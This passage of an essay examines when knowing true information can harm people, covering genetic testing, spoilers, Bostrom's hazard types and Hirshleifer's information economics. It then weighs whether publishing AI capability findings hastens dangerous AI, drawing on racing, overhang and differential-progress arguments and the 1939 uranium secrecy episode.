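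Lerman and colleagues interviewed relatives of people with hereditary breast and ovarian cancer linked to the gene BRCA1, and 57 percent declined a free genetic test. Quaid and Morris found similar behavior among people offered a free test for Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age. The child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting it. A positive result might change that person's decisions about having children, work or savings, and a negative one would be a great relief. But someone whose plans would be the same either way gets only the emotional effect of the result, and may reasonably decline the test if she expects bad news to hurt more than good news would help.

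Refusals don't prove that people dislike knowing, though. One reason relatives in the BRCA1 survey gave was that they might lose their health insurance. A woman who declines for that reason may be willing to know her own risk, and the test would be harmless to her if she could keep the result to herself.

### Do spoilers reduce enjoyment?

Spoilers are easier to study because an experimenter can give two groups the same story and reveal the ending to only one. The results have been mixed.

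The best-known experiments are in Leavitt and Christenfeld's *Story Spoilers Don't Spoil Stories* (2011). They recruited 819 psychology students in San Diego and used twelve short stories by writers such as Agatha Christie, Roald Dahl and Anton Chekhov. Each student read three stories: one unaltered, one after a separate paragraph that gave away the ending as if by accident, and one with such a paragraph as its opening. The students rated each story from 1 to 10.

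Readers preferred the spoiled stories. Mysteries scored 7.29 with a spoiler and 6.60 without, stories with an ironic twist 6.20 and 5.79, and more literary stories 5.50 and 5.03. The differences were modest, but eleven of the twelve stories scored at least slightly higher when spoiled. The spoiler paragraph made no difference when it was part of the story. Leavitt and Christenfeld suggested that knowing the outcome helps readers follow the plot and notice details, and that people keep avoiding spoilers because nobody can compare first readings of the same story with and without one.

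Later experiments had mixed results. Levine, Betzner and Autry tried to replicate the finding with 215 psychology students, randomly assigned to different versions of the stories. OnFiction's *Spoiler Alert! Not all Spoilers Reduce Enjoyment of Short Stories* (2017) describes the design, and its title indicates that some spoilers, though not all, reduced enjoyment, contrary to the earlier finding. Johnson and Rosenbaum also found in 2015 that spoilers could harm the experience. According to the University of Maine's *Spoilers aren’t all rotten, they can enhance thrills for some moviegoers*, readers in general found unspoiled short stories more fun, moving and suspenseful. For film and television, the two researchers found only small effects that depended on other factors.

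Spoilers seem to do less harm than people expect. CQUniversity's *Don't tell me* describes a series of 2016 studies in which participants still reported high enjoyment of short stories, mystery fiction and films after a spoiler. Once they were absorbed in the story, their emotional connection to it tended to outweigh what they already knew.

Some people use spoilers to protect themselves. *Spoilers as Self-Protection* (Brookes, Rosenbaum and Ellithorpe, 2024) describes a study in which 189 students watched an episode of a television series where an alien takes the form of a boy's father. Just before the climax, the students could choose to read a review that gave away the ending or one that didn't. Those who were more worried about the characters became more worried about their own distress, and were then more likely to choose the spoiler. Students who chose the spoiler did not differ from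 the others in enjoyment or suspense at the end. Because the students made their own choice, the study doesn't show how an unwanted spoiler would have affected those who avoided it. It does suggest that the effect of a spoiler depends on the viewer, and that knowing the ending can be a relief to an anxious one.

In the newest experiment, reported in *The effects of spoiler types on audience immersion* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), 76 students watched seventeen minutes of a suspense film. Three groups first received a spoiler, one as video clips, one as a spoken summary and one as a written summary. A fourth group saw the film without a spoiler, and a fifth saw it with the shots out of order. The groups did not differ reliably in emotional engagement or in the sense of being inside the story. Students who saw the video spoiler understood the plot better than those who saw no spoiler.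 But each group had only 14 to 16 members, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest loss of pleasure. The students also had to count the stickers on a character's clothes during the film, so they were not watching it the way most people watch a thriller.

In *The Fear of Knowing*, a 2025 essay collection, Spiegel introduces Rosenbaum's review of more than a decade of research on spoilers. The experiments have become more sophisticated, but their results still differ and sometimes contradict one another. Spiegel argues that most suspense does not depend on ignorance of the outcome, and that the current fear of spoilers is only about twenty-five years old.

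On average, a spoiler probably does the reader little harm, and sometimes it does none or helps. These averages come mostly from students who read or watched something a researcher had picked, so they are weaker evidence about a fan who has waited two years for the last book in a series. If she wants to find out the ending by reading the book, a friend who tells her has frustrated that wish, even if she ends up liking the book just as much.

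### Not using information well

Good's proof also requires the person to draw the right conclusions from what she sees and then choose the best act. People often fail at one or the other.

True information can harm people by tempting them away from the act they know is best. A recovering alcoholic who reads about a fine Bordeaux may drink even though he knows he would do better not to. The proof that learning can't hurt assumes that a person can always do what she would have done without the information, but the alcoholic may not be able to. Bostrom also gives milder examples, such as an advertising jingle that stays in your head while you are trying to think about something else.

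Failing to draw the right conclusion from a fact can do just as much harm. Bostrom describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who spun a wheel of fortune in front of people before asking them how many countries there are in Africa. Those who saw a higher number tended to give a higher estimate. The number was true information about the wheel, but it was irrelevant to the question. An ideal reasoner would not have changed her estimate, so seeing the number could not have made her worse off.

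A true fact can also harm someone because of a false belief they already hold. Bostrom imagines a man named Bob who believes he must do whatever a certain scripture commands, but does not know that it commands him to drink sea water. If somebody tells him about the command, he will make himself ill. Telling him more, such as what sea water does to the kidneys, might help, whereas keeping him ignorant of the passage leaves him at risk if someone else mentions it.

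Accurate information can also correct a false belief that was useful. People who overestimate their abilities may be happier and more persuasive than they would be if they saw themselves realistically. If employers reward confidence, someone who loses confidence after a frank assessment could miss a promotion. Bostrom adds that society may gain from the overconfidence of inventors and entrepreneurs who would never have started had they known the odds. In that case, knowing the odds might save an inventor from wasting ten years but leave everyone else worse off.

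The closest real counterpart to the deadly images in Langford's fiction is a 1997 Japanese television cartoon that showed an explosion with a strobe effect, after which 685 children went to hospital by ambulance. Flickering lights can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, although Bostrom notes that mass hysteria may account for some of the cases. None of the children suffered lasting damage. The cartoon may not count as an information hazard, because the children were hurt by the flicker rather than by anything they learned, and a written account of the scene is safe to read.

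In many of these cases, people can take precautions that don't require ignorance. Someone who expects to be tempted can arrange beforehand to be unable to give in, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Researchers who test a drug, however, do avoid knowing which patients have received it, so that their hopes can't bias the results.

### When other people react to what you know

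Other people may act differently once they think you know something, unlike the weather, which does not change because you have read the forecast. Good's proof leaves out this effect.

A blackmailer needs his victim to know about the threat. If she never opens his letter, he gains nothing by publishing her secret, except perhaps revenge. Once she has read it, he can demand money. Bostrom calls this a commitment hazard because the information makes it harder for her to stick to a course of action, in this case not paying.

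His other example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose winning is worth 10 to you, losing is worth 4, and a crash is far worse than either. If you can see the road, your rival may expect you to swerve at the last moment, and so keep going. You then swerve and get 4. If you visibly put on a blindfold, you can no longer time a swerve. Your rival has to give way to avoid a crash, and you get 10. You are therefore 6 worse off for knowing the distance between the cars.

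The blindfold only helps if your rival sees it. Otherwise he may keep going, and you will crash. If you could secretly see through the cloth, you would still win, and you could save yourself if he turned out to be reckless. Your rival's belief that you can see is what makes you lose. Likewise, the danger to the doctors who knew how Stalin's wife had died came from others' belief that they knew. Bostrom's other examples include women in early modern Europe whose supposed knowledge of birth control or the occult may have put them at greater risk of being charged with witchcraft.

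Companies sometimes arrange not to know things for this reason. Taylor describes a large technology firm that does not let its engineers read the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. Instead, lawyers read it and give the engineers guidelines. One purpose is to let the company say it is not knowingly breaking the law if a court ever calls the engineers as witnesses. This protects the firm from prosecutors and has little to do with the engineers' own good.

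### Facts that hurt when everyone learns them

A group can be worse off because everyone in it learns a fact that would have benefited any one member who learned it alone. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed an important case in 1971.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagines a community in which every member has 100 units of corn now. Next year each will receive 200 more if the harvest is good, which has a probability of 0.6, and 80 more if it is bad. They can trade claims to next year's corn, including claims that pay out only after a good harvest or only after a bad one. If one member secretly learns that the harvest will be good, he can sell his claims to corn after a bad harvest, which he alone knows are worthless, and buy 133 more units of corn that will actually exist. On Hirshleifer's utility scale, being able to find out in secret raises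 his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns the same fact, prices change and nobody will buy the worthless claims, so each member ends up with the corn he started with and expected utility stays at 9.54.

In that example, public knowledge is useless but harmless because everyone starts with the same claims. It becomes harmful when people start with different claims and would like to share the risk. Suppose one farmer lives on a hill and another in a valley. In a wet year the hill farmer harvests 196 bushels and the valley farmer 4, and in a dry year these harvests are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Suppose a harvest is worth its square root to the farmer who has it, so each extra bushel matters less than the one before.

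If the farmers agree in advance to share equally, each gets 100 bushels, worth 10, whatever the weather. If somebody announces the weather before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to sign. Each then faces an even chance of 196 bushels, worth 14, and 4 bushels, worth 2, for an average of 8. Since 64 bushels for certain would also be worth 8, each farmer should be willing to give up as many as 36 bushels to prevent the announcement.

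Now suppose that only the hill farmer knows the weather. He can refuse to share in wet years and agree in dry ones, which gives him an average of 12 and lowers the valley farmer's to 6. Knowing the weather therefore helps him at his neighbor's expense when only he knows it, but both farmers are worse off when they both know it.

Hirshleifer proved that, in general, people who dislike risk would pay an outsider who knew the future not to reveal it before they had traded. He also gave two reasons why the harm may be limited. If people can still change what they produce, for example by planting a different crop, an announcement can help them choose better, which can offset the lost chance to share risk. And if they have already traded, the announcement comes too late to harm them. Hirshleifer thought the second case was more realistic.

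*The Two Faces of Information*, a later economic model, weighs the two effects in a setting where people have no formal insurance contracts. Public information helps people prepare for shocks on their own but makes it harder for them to trade risks with others. When trading risks is the better protection, the information does harm on balance, even if it is free and precise.

Health insurance depends on the same kind of ignorance. Bostrom points out that healthy people subsidize sick ones partly because nobody knows in advance which group they will be in. If everyone could find out from a genetic test, people with good results would have less reason to buy insurance. If customers knew their results but insurers didn't, those at high risk would buy more insurance, premiums would rise, and lower-risk customers would leave. Bostrom adds that a complete collapse of the market is unrealistic, since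 much of a person's health depends on chance and on things other than genes.

### Two coffee shops

The farmers want different things once they know the weather. Taylor looked for a case in which people with exactly the same goal do worse because they learned something.

In her example, Alice and Bob want to meet for coffee but can't contact each other. They know of only one shop nearby, Carol's, so both go there. Then Derek, who owns another shop, puts up a billboard that they both see. If his shop is about as good as Carol's, neither can tell where the other will go. Suppose meeting is worth 10 to them and missing each other is worth nothing. Before the billboard, they get 10. If each now picks a shop by tossing a coin, they meet half the time and get 5 on average.

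Taylor saw problems with her own example. If Derek's shop is much better, Alice and Bob will both go there and be glad they saw the billboard, and if it is much worse, both will ignore it. The billboard predictably does harm only if the shops are about equally good. Even then, Alice and Bob would avoid the harm if both followed a simple rule, such as keeping to the older shop. She concluded that such cases exist but are odd, and that cases in which people's interests conflict are far easier to find.

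Bostrom gives a less contrived example. Hundreds of fans are driving to a music festival and reach a junction where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver's own hunch has a two-thirds chance of being right. The first two cars happen to turn right. The third driver's hunch is to turn left, but he reasons that two people are less likely to be wrong than one, so he follows them. Everyone behind him does the same. No driver makes a mistake in following the others, but the group loses the information in the later drivers' hunches. With probability 1/9, the first two drivers are both wrong, everybody gets lost, and the organizers cancel the festival. In thick fog, unable to see the cars ahead, each driver would have had to rely on his own hunch. About two-thirds would have arrived, and the rest could have followed the sound of the music.

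### Which agents can be harmed this way?

In a comment on Taylor's argument, Yudkowsky proposed separating these cases from ordinary secrets, which would include the hill farmer's private forecast. He wanted a technical word for the rarer case in which knowing a fact harms the person who knows it, or a group's shared knowledge harms the group. He wrote that secrets exist among rational agents, but individual and group infohazards exist only among "causal decision theorists, humans, and other such weird creatures".

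A causal decision theorist chooses whichever act will have the best consequences from now on, and treats other people's past decisions and predictions as fixed. Once the blackmailer's letter has arrived, she pays if exposure would be worse. A blackmailer who can predict this has a reason to write to her. The alternative theories Yudkowsky favors tell an agent to follow the policy she would have wanted all along. Someone who is known never to pay gets no letters from a blackmailer who understands her, so she can safely learn anything about her own secrets. Similarly, a driver who follows such a policy does not need a blindfold to hold his course in a game of chicken.

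The same reasoning applies to groups. If two farmers would share the harvest after hearing the forecast, because both would have wanted to beforehand, they lose nothing by hearing it. Ordinary people can get much the same protection by signing a contract early, as Hirshleifer's traders do when they finish trading before the news arrives.

Yudkowsky offered this as a remark, not a proof, and it depends on agents being able to predict each other well. It also fits spoilers badly. A reader can enjoy suspense without making any mistake in reasoning, and once she knows the ending, no change of decision theory will restore the suspense. Counting her as one of the "weird creatures" means treating a taste for suspense as a human peculiarity, which may be fair but does not make her irrational.

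In the same discussion, he insisted on measuring harm by the values of the people who learn the fact. A truth that leads them to do something they want is not an infohazard for them, even if an outsider dislikes what they do. His example of a group infohazard comes from a fictional world where wizards can turn one substance into another. If all the wizards learned that they could make antimatter, which explodes on contact with ordinary matter, they would all be in danger. A careful wizard who was the only one to know would be safe, at least until the others found out.

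## How can a finding be risky because it speeds up research?

Unlike the wizards' antimatter, a method that speeds up AI research can endanger people without anyone being careless or malicious. Each developer uses it as intended, to build better systems. Powerful systems then arrive sooner, leaving less time to work out how to make them safe.

Researchers often express the gain as "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With the training method that needs a tenth of the usual chips, a company that owns 10,000 can build what would have taken 100,000 before. If the first dangerous system needs 100,000 chips by the old method, the company can now build it without waiting to buy 90,000 more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues more generally that fast progress in software could let the leading labs build AGI much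 sooner. If other labs can easily replicate a breakthrough, they catch up soon after.

The gain can also feed on itself, because better models help with research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, writes the pace of progress as

φ(F) × (xK)^ε

K is a lab's total computing power, x is the share it spends on capabilities research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is with a model of capability F. Gan sets the exponent ε at one half, so doubling the research compute raises the pace of research by about 41 percent. A method that made each research chip do the work of two would presumably have the same effect, and the better models it led to would then raise the pace again. Gan assumes an 18-month "takeoff", which starts when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. With the same compute, research is ten times as fast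 at the end as at the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which uses the same equation, reports a 28-fold rise once growth in compute is included. These figures follow a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not measurements.

### How a finding reaches other developers

A finding speeds up other people's research most directly when the method itself gets out, either because someone publishes it or because an employee who knows it takes a job elsewhere. Bostrom notes that firms also learn by watching how a rival makes and markets its products and by taking those products apart. He calls the danger to the rival a competitiveness hazard, which can arise even if nobody wants to hurt anyone. His example is a job applicant who loses to someone who knew more.

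Sometimes learning that a method exists is enough to make it worth a rival's while to search for it. Suppose a search for a cheaper way to train models would cost a lab $20 million, and success would be worth $100 million. If the lab's managers put the chance of success at one in ten, the search is worth $10 million on average, which is less than it costs. If a competitor then announces that it has found such a method, without explaining how it works, the managers may raise their estimate to one in two, which makes the search worth $50 million on average.

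Drawing attention to a method can speed up research even if the method is already published. Leake, who wants people to stop publishing ideas about AI, argues that an idea can be more or less public. Hardly anyone focuses on exactly the ideas that would help them most, so pointing to a published one can still change what they work on. If an idea has had 85 percent of its possible effect, Leake would rather not raise that to 87 percent. Calling the idea dangerous doesn't help, because a warning that something is powerful also draws attention to it. This argument applies best to neglected papers, since one more blog post about a technique that every lab already uses can have little effect.

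A finding can also bring in money. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* predicts that more efficient methods will increase spending on computing power, both in real terms and as a share of GDP. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models unusually efficiently, many people predicted instead that AI companies would need fewer chips. More spending on computing power leads to more findings, because researchers need that power for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes this effect in a model of the length of task that AI can complete. In that model, growth in task length is proportional to growth in computing power.

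Even a method that mainly makes AI easier to use can attract investment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give answers people would rate highly. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021, saw it as a first step toward alignment. Critics later blamed it for much of ChatGPT's success and the investment that followed. Christiano thought OpenAI's decision to build an assistant for ordinary users and make it easy to access mattered more, and that training on good sample conversations would have worked about as well as RLHF.

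### Why every lab wants to know

Suppose neither of two competing labs knows a certain method. They have a reasonable amount of time for safety work, and each can expect an outcome worth 3. If only one lab learns the method and uses it, that lab pulls ahead and gets 4, while the other gets 0. If both use it, neither has a lead, both have less time for safety work, and each gets 1. In the table, Lab A's outcome comes first.

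| | Lab B doesn't know the method | Lab B knows and uses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A doesn't know the method** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A knows and uses it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lab A does better with the method whether or not Lab B has it. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B doesn't have the method, and 1 instead of 0 if B does. The same goes for B. Both labs therefore want to learn the method, but if both do, each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if nobody had found it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. This result is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns a person deciding alone, because here each lab's use of the method lowers what the other can get.

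The figures also suggest who is likely to publish. If only Lab A has the method, publishing it would cut A's outcome from 4 to 1, so A has a selfish reason to keep it secret. A university researcher who finds the same method, or a safety researcher who comes across it by accident, has no lead to protect and may gain a reputation by publishing. Publication would speed up the technology whoever did it, but only the labs have a competitive reason for secrecy.

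The table leaves out people outside the labs. Standard economic models of investment races assume that a company that fails loses at most what it invested. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this assumption fails for AGI, because a catastrophe would harm the winner, the loser and everyone else. Meanwhile, the fear of coming second makes waiting less attractive. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

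Suppose that when both labs use the method, a catastrophe is so likely that each gets −1 instead of 1. A lab whose rival uses the method then does better without it, because it gets 0 instead of −1. This turns the dilemma into a game of chicken, in which each lab hopes the other will hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) leaves open whether one should race against an opponent who is certain to race.

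A published finding also shows rivals how much progress its discoverer has made. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* analyzes states racing to build a dangerous military technology that can trade safety for speed. If the states learn that they are far apart, they compete less, but learning about rivals can also make them compete more. The races are usually most dangerous when a small lead makes a big difference to the chance of winning. News of a finding may therefore weaken or intensify competition, apart from any effect of the method itself.

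### How much sooner?

Publishing a method makes a difference only to the extent that others would not have found it anyway. A simple model with made-up inputs illustrates how this limits the effect.

Measure progress in months of work at today's pace. Suppose a method raises the pace by a fraction b, and others will rediscover it in T months if its discoverer says nothing. If she publishes today, the field gets through (1 + b)T months of work by the rediscovery date. If she keeps quiet, it gets through T. Publication has therefore put the field bT months of work ahead. From then on everyone has the method and the pace is 1 + b either way, so this lead neither grows nor shrinks. At the new pace, the lead is worth

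bT / (1 + b)

months, and every later milestone comes that much sooner.

If the method raises the pace by 5 percent and others would rediscover it in a year, b is 0.05 and T is 12. The field gains 0.6 months of work, which brings later milestones forward by 0.6 / 1.05 = 0.57 months, or about 17 days. If rediscovery would have taken three years, they come about 52 days sooner. A milestone six months away comes about nine days sooner, because the method has less time to help.

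Some findings save time once without raising the pace of research. Publishing such a finding brings forward milestones that come before others would have found it, but not later ones. Suppose a method saves two months of work, and others would find it in month 12. If the discoverer publishes today, a milestone eight months away arrives in six. A milestone 20 months away arrives in 18 whether or not she publishes, because the field would gain the same two months in month 12 anyway.

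A real finding may have both one-off and lasting effects. A cheaper training method is a one-off gain in efficiency, but researchers who use the resulting model in their work will get more done before others would have found the method, and they keep what they have learned. Investors whom the finding attracts early also have a lasting effect if they pay for chips or laboratories that the field would otherwise have got later.

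Forecasts of deliberate delays show a similar contrast between a one-off change and a lasting one. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout takeoff, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep working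 with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Disputes about a particular finding are often disputes about T. Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF eventually, and guessed that his own work on it and on early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. A critic answered that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT's release. The critic did not count Anthropic's system, because many of the same people worked there. Nobody can rerun history without the finding, so estimates of T depend largely on how inevitable people think discoveries are.

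### Is sooner worse?

In one simple model, it is good for dangerous technology to arrive sooner, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Cotton-Barratt, in *Week 8*, a set of lecture notes on progress and existential risk, supposes that the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is, and that it fades once technology is advanced enough. Under these assumptions, a finding that speeds up research makes everyone safer because it shortens the dangerous period. If that period lasts four years and carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 19 percent. At twice the speed, it lasts two years and the total risk falls to about 10 percent.

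Gan distinguishes "state risk", which builds up every month that a system of a given capability is in use, from "step risk", which comes from training a stronger system. Slower progress increases state risk, because people live longer with each generation of systems, and doesn't change step risk. In Gan's model, slowing down helps only because safety researchers use the extra time to learn things that reduce both risks later. Whether faster progress is more dangerous therefore depends largely on how much they learn per month, and on whether they would learn faster if everything else sped up too.

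Several recent writers think safety research and regulation wouldn't keep up with faster AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. Researchers can easily tell whether a model has become better at mathematics, but not whether it has become more trustworthy. Governments may also respond to rapid progress with rushed or unenforceable rules. *Against racing to AGI* adds that racing leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability, and that competition draws people and computing power away from safety.

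Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came to a similar view later than some. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland agrees that extra time would reduce the risk but disagrees about how much, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

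Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses an example from the AI Futures Project in which development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance would fall to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk, the government capped it, and the leading companies could spare about a year without losing their lead. Both percentages are judgments by people who already believe that the danger is great. Someone who thought the risk at full speed was 2 percent would expect much less benefit from the delay.

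### The case against waiting

The main argument that delay can backfire concerns an *overhang*. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word for when the leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. Suppose a law limits how much computing power companies may use for training, while factories keep making chips. When the law lapses, the companies can use all the chips at once, and progress that would have taken years may take months. For this to happen, the restriction must end suddenly (or companies must find a way around it), and progress must be able to catch up with where it would have been without the restriction.

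Unpublished methods can pile up too. If three labs each keep back a different method that doubles efficiency, and all three methods leak in the same month, each lab gains the other two methods and becomes four times as efficient. A lab that had none of the three becomes eight times as efficient. If the labs had published a year apart, outsiders would have had time to get used to each improvement. Secrecy still delayed progress before the leak, though, and some of that delay may remain afterwards. A restriction on chips also slows the discovery of methods if researchers need chips to find them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* accordingly projects long delays if growth in computing power slows, including a seven-year delay for one demanding milestone. But it assumes that AI can't make rapid progress through better software alone, and Amodei's account of AI speeding up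 its own development makes that assumption less safe than it looked in 2025.

Christiano used the overhang argument to defend RLHF. He argued that if researchers had avoided making models more useful, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and the change would have been more abrupt when they realized what it could do. He also preferred a world in which training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because companies that are spending little can increase their spending very quickly. He thought these effects would cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of holding back RLHF.

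Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument for hurrying to avoid a hardware overhang, which held that if the most capable AIs always needed a large share of the world's chips, no single breakthrough could suddenly release thousands of them. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this a pretty bad argument and racing ahead suicidal, because people are too far from knowing how to align such systems. A gradual approach helps little if the last step is fatal anyway. Christiano expects alignment to be difficult but solvable by studying real systems, so he has more reason to care whether the approach is gradual.

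Waiting could also mean more deaths from causes other than AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that a superintelligence might have saved many of them by curing diseases and aging. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if superintelligence went well. If an immediate launch had a probability x of killing everyone, it would then raise their life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97 percent. When he includes safety research that reduces the risk over time, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for months or a few years. This calculation counts only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and notes that counting them could justify even very long delays if these made human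 extinction less likely.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can test the real system. Christiano similarly thinks that most of the useful safety work will happen on systems close to posing a risk. If they are right, a finding that speeds up early progress toward AGI may do little harm, and may even help.

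In the earlier example, publication makes every milestone after the rediscovery date arrive 17 days sooner, so the time between those milestones stays the same. If others would have rediscovered the method before AI became dangerous, the critical period starts 17 days sooner but lasts just as long. Safety researchers lose 17 days of work on weaker systems, which by Amodei's reasoning was a small loss in 2023 and a larger one in 2026. If nobody would have found the method until the critical period or later, publishing it shortens that period, when each day matters most.

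Bostrom's plan also needs someone who can pause. A lab with a long lead can stop for six months to test its system, but if its methods have spread to ten competitors, they all have to stop for the pause to work. Spreading findings could therefore prevent the pause that was supposed to make moving fast early on acceptable.

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For instance, development might move to less scrupulous countries, or a government might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce the pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, has similar doubts about halting AI development and then resuming it in a worse position, but thinks choosing its speed is different. A researcher can withhold one paper without a treaty or inspectors, so most of Bostrom's list doesn't apply to her. She might still add slightly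 to an overhang and slightly delay a cure for sick people.

### Differential progress

A finding can speed up safety work as well as capabilities research. Cotton-Barratt's simple model leaves this out because it represents progress as a single quantity. If progress has several dimensions, such as technology and people's ability to coordinate, the total risk also depends on the order in which advances arrive. The resulting advice, which Cotton-Barratt calls the principle of differential progress, is to hold back risky technologies and speed up whatever protects against them. People probably can't change which technologies they will eventually develop, but they may be able to change the order. He adds that speeding things up is usually easier than holding them back.

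For example, suppose that at the present pace researchers need 60 months to learn how to control a dangerous kind of AI, and developers need 62 months to build it. The researchers would finish two months before the AI is built. A finding that saves the researchers four months and the developers one would bring the AI sooner but widen this margin to five months. A finding that saves the researchers one month and the developers four would mean the AI is built a month before anyone knows how to control it.

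Gan has modeled how much a lab could lower the chance of catastrophe by changing the direction of its research but not the speed. In the model, a lab divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent, without delaying any new capability. Letting the lab slow its capabilities research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point, as long as customers lose no more service than in the first case. Slowing down becomes more worthwhile if customers are allowed to lose more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also treats the danger from AI as something people can change, rather than as a roll of dice with fixed odds.

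Leake's case against publishing is an application of differential progress. In Leake's view, a researcher should ask whether an idea helps alignment more than it helps capabilities, and the answer is almost always no. A method for understanding or steering a model will help anyone who wants to build one, and most of those people are not working on alignment. A few changes can also turn a design for an aligned AI into a design for a dangerous one. And alignment research has more steps that must be done in sequence than capabilities research does, so it can't make up for lost time by hiring more people.

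Leake also considers the objection that alignment researchers need to read each other's work. Leake concedes that secrecy would make their task harder and that they have no good system for sharing ideas privately, but argues that capabilities researchers would lose more. In Leake's view, people who choose to work on alignment probably think more clearly about what they need and so depend less on outside ideas. Leake adds that a researcher whose results would have only a small effect should still withhold them, because many small effects add up.

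Having more capabilities researchers than alignment researchers does not by itself mean that publishing an idea favors capabilities. If an idea makes everyone who reads it 1 percent more productive, both fields finish about 1 percent sooner, and whichever was going to finish first still does, regardless of their sizes. Publication favors capabilities only if the idea is more useful there or the larger field is quicker to exploit it. Both are plausible, since a larger field has more people who might notice an unexpected use and more money to try it. Leake's claim that alignment researchers depend less on outside ideas is weaker, because it rests only on a guess about what kind of people they are.

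Christiano sees the same trade-off differently. He expects safety research to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, because few people do it and they are not trying to speed up capabilities. He also thinks researchers have to build basic solutions such as RLHF before they can learn where these fail and develop something better. But he thinks researchers who justify a project by calling it alignment should also be able to explain how it helps with an important way AI systems could fail. This test is less strict than Leake's, because a project could pass it and still help capabilities more than safety.

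Either test requires guessing what others will do with a result. Cotton-Barratt warns that the way to a safe version of a future technology can look almost the same today as the way to a dangerous one. Some findings also have both safe and dangerous uses. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that an AI system that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

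## How much have publication and secrecy changed the pace of research?

Nobody can directly observe how long others would have taken to make a discovery, but a few historical cases come close to showing it. Physicists kept some results secret in 1940, and historians can check when their rivals reached the same results. OpenAI announced a new kind of model in 2024 without explaining how to build it, and competitors had to work that out themselves. In both cases, several groups may have been about to make the same discovery anyway.

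### Uranium in 1939

A uranium nucleus hit by a neutron can split, or fission, and release energy. If it also releases two or more neutrons, these can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. At the start of 1939 physicists knew about fission but did not yet know that it released extra neutrons.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. According to the historian Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on private papers and interviews, Szilard suggested to the head of physics at Oxford in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic. The chain reactions he had in mind at the time would not have worked, and some colleagues suspected he had patented his ideas to make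 money.

By February 1939 Szilard was in New York and the danger looked more real. He wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was working on the same question. According to Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, the letter proposed that physicists discuss the matter privately and not publish if fission did release neutrons. The French read it less urgently. Szilard had written that he was only explaining a cable he might send later, and weeks passed without one. Meanwhile Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot that he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but did not mention secrecy. In mid-March the French announced in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

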